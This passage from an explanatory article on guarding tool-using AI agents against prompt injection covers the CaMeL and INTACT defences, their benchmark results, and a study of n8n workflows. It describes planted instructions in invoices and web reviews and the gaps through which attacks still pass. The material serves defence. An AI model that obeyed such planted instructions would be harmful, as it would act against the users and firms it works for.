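4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the values against the firm's rules. A total from a PDF may go into the accounting system, for example, but nothing from a PDF may become the address of an email.

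If an invoice contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, it may mislead the second model, but that model can't send anything because the program has no step for sending and the model can't add one. The planted text can still make the second model return a wrong total.

On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools such as email and banking, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an agent without it. That loss is modest, but it would probably be larger for a browser agent, because CaMeL has to write its program before it reads the data, while an agent on an unfamiliar portal often can't choose its next click until it has read the page. The firm also has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

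Iqbal designed INTACT specifically for web pages. It records which company's code created each element on the page, then shows the model one element at a time, with a list of the steps so far but without the text of any other element. The model can propose an action only on the element it is shown, and the harness allows only actions that the element supports. Suppose a customer review on the portal tells agents to press the button that closes the account. When the model reads the review, it can propose an action only on the review, which has nothing to press, and it no longer sees the review when it is shown the button.

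Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real web pages with added attacks. With a conventional agent that planned from the whole page, 73.1% of the attacks got through the planning stage. With INTACT, 12.8% did, and each of those led at most to a request for the user's consent. Showing the model one element at a time disrupted 3.7% of ordinary tasks and slowed the agent, although Iqbal expects that handling elements in parallel could remove most of the delay.

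The design therefore turns the remaining attacks into approval requests, and a clerk who approves without reading would let them through. INTACT also assumes that the site's owner is honest, and it trusts whatever the site's own server delivers. If the portal stores customer reviews on its own server, INTACT would treat a link in a hostile review as the portal's own and might follow it without requesting approval. It does not address attacks that spread over several pages. It may also have difficulty with a list of 40 identical Download buttons unless each button's description includes its invoice.

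The isolation still has an advantage over labelling the untrusted parts of a page. Iqbal cites a test of an earlier defence that hid labelled regions from the model. When one element was mislabelled, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% rate for a defence that relied on instructions to the model. Labels are easy to get wrong on real pages. On the sites Iqbal examined, the browser's standard records attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself.

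### What builders put between a model and an action

Few published workflows use even the simpler limits. Tang and colleagues studied 6,003 n8n workflows and traced how the language model's output in each could reach an outside action, such as sending a message or writing to a database.

| Path from the model to an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through at least one control step | 2,509 | 41.8% |
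| Direct | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| Through a person | 167 | 2.8% |
| No path found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| Model step not traceable | 372 | 6.2% |

Model output could reach an external action in 4,268 workflows, or 71% of the total. About 4% of those 4,268 workflows had a person somewhere between the output and the action, and 37% had nothing between them.

The largest group looks safer than it is, because a control step can be either a real check, such as one that rejects a negative total, or just a branch that sends German invoices to one folder and French ones to another. Tang and colleagues also put a workflow in the human group if any of its paths went through a person, and in the control-step group if any path had a control step, even if another path led straight to an action. The true number of workflows with at least one unguarded path is therefore probably higher than 1,592.

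However, many public workflows are examples and tutorials, and a firm that adapts one may add its own checks. Some of the outside actions are minor, such as posting a summary in a chat channel. The files show how people designed the workflows but don't record what happened when they ran.

In one of the published workflows, a user uploads an invoice to Slack, software turns the image into text, and a Claude model extracts the fields. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database of earlier ones. If the comparison is unclear, a person decides in Slack whether to record the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. The model has no direct access to the database, so it can't delete a record or invent a new kind of action.

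Even this careful design doesn't fully check the extracted fields against the original invoice. If the model reads €412.50 as €472.50, the number has the right format and matches no earlier invoice, so the code doesn't send it for human review. The wholesaler could catch this particular error by comparing the total with its own order for the hinges.
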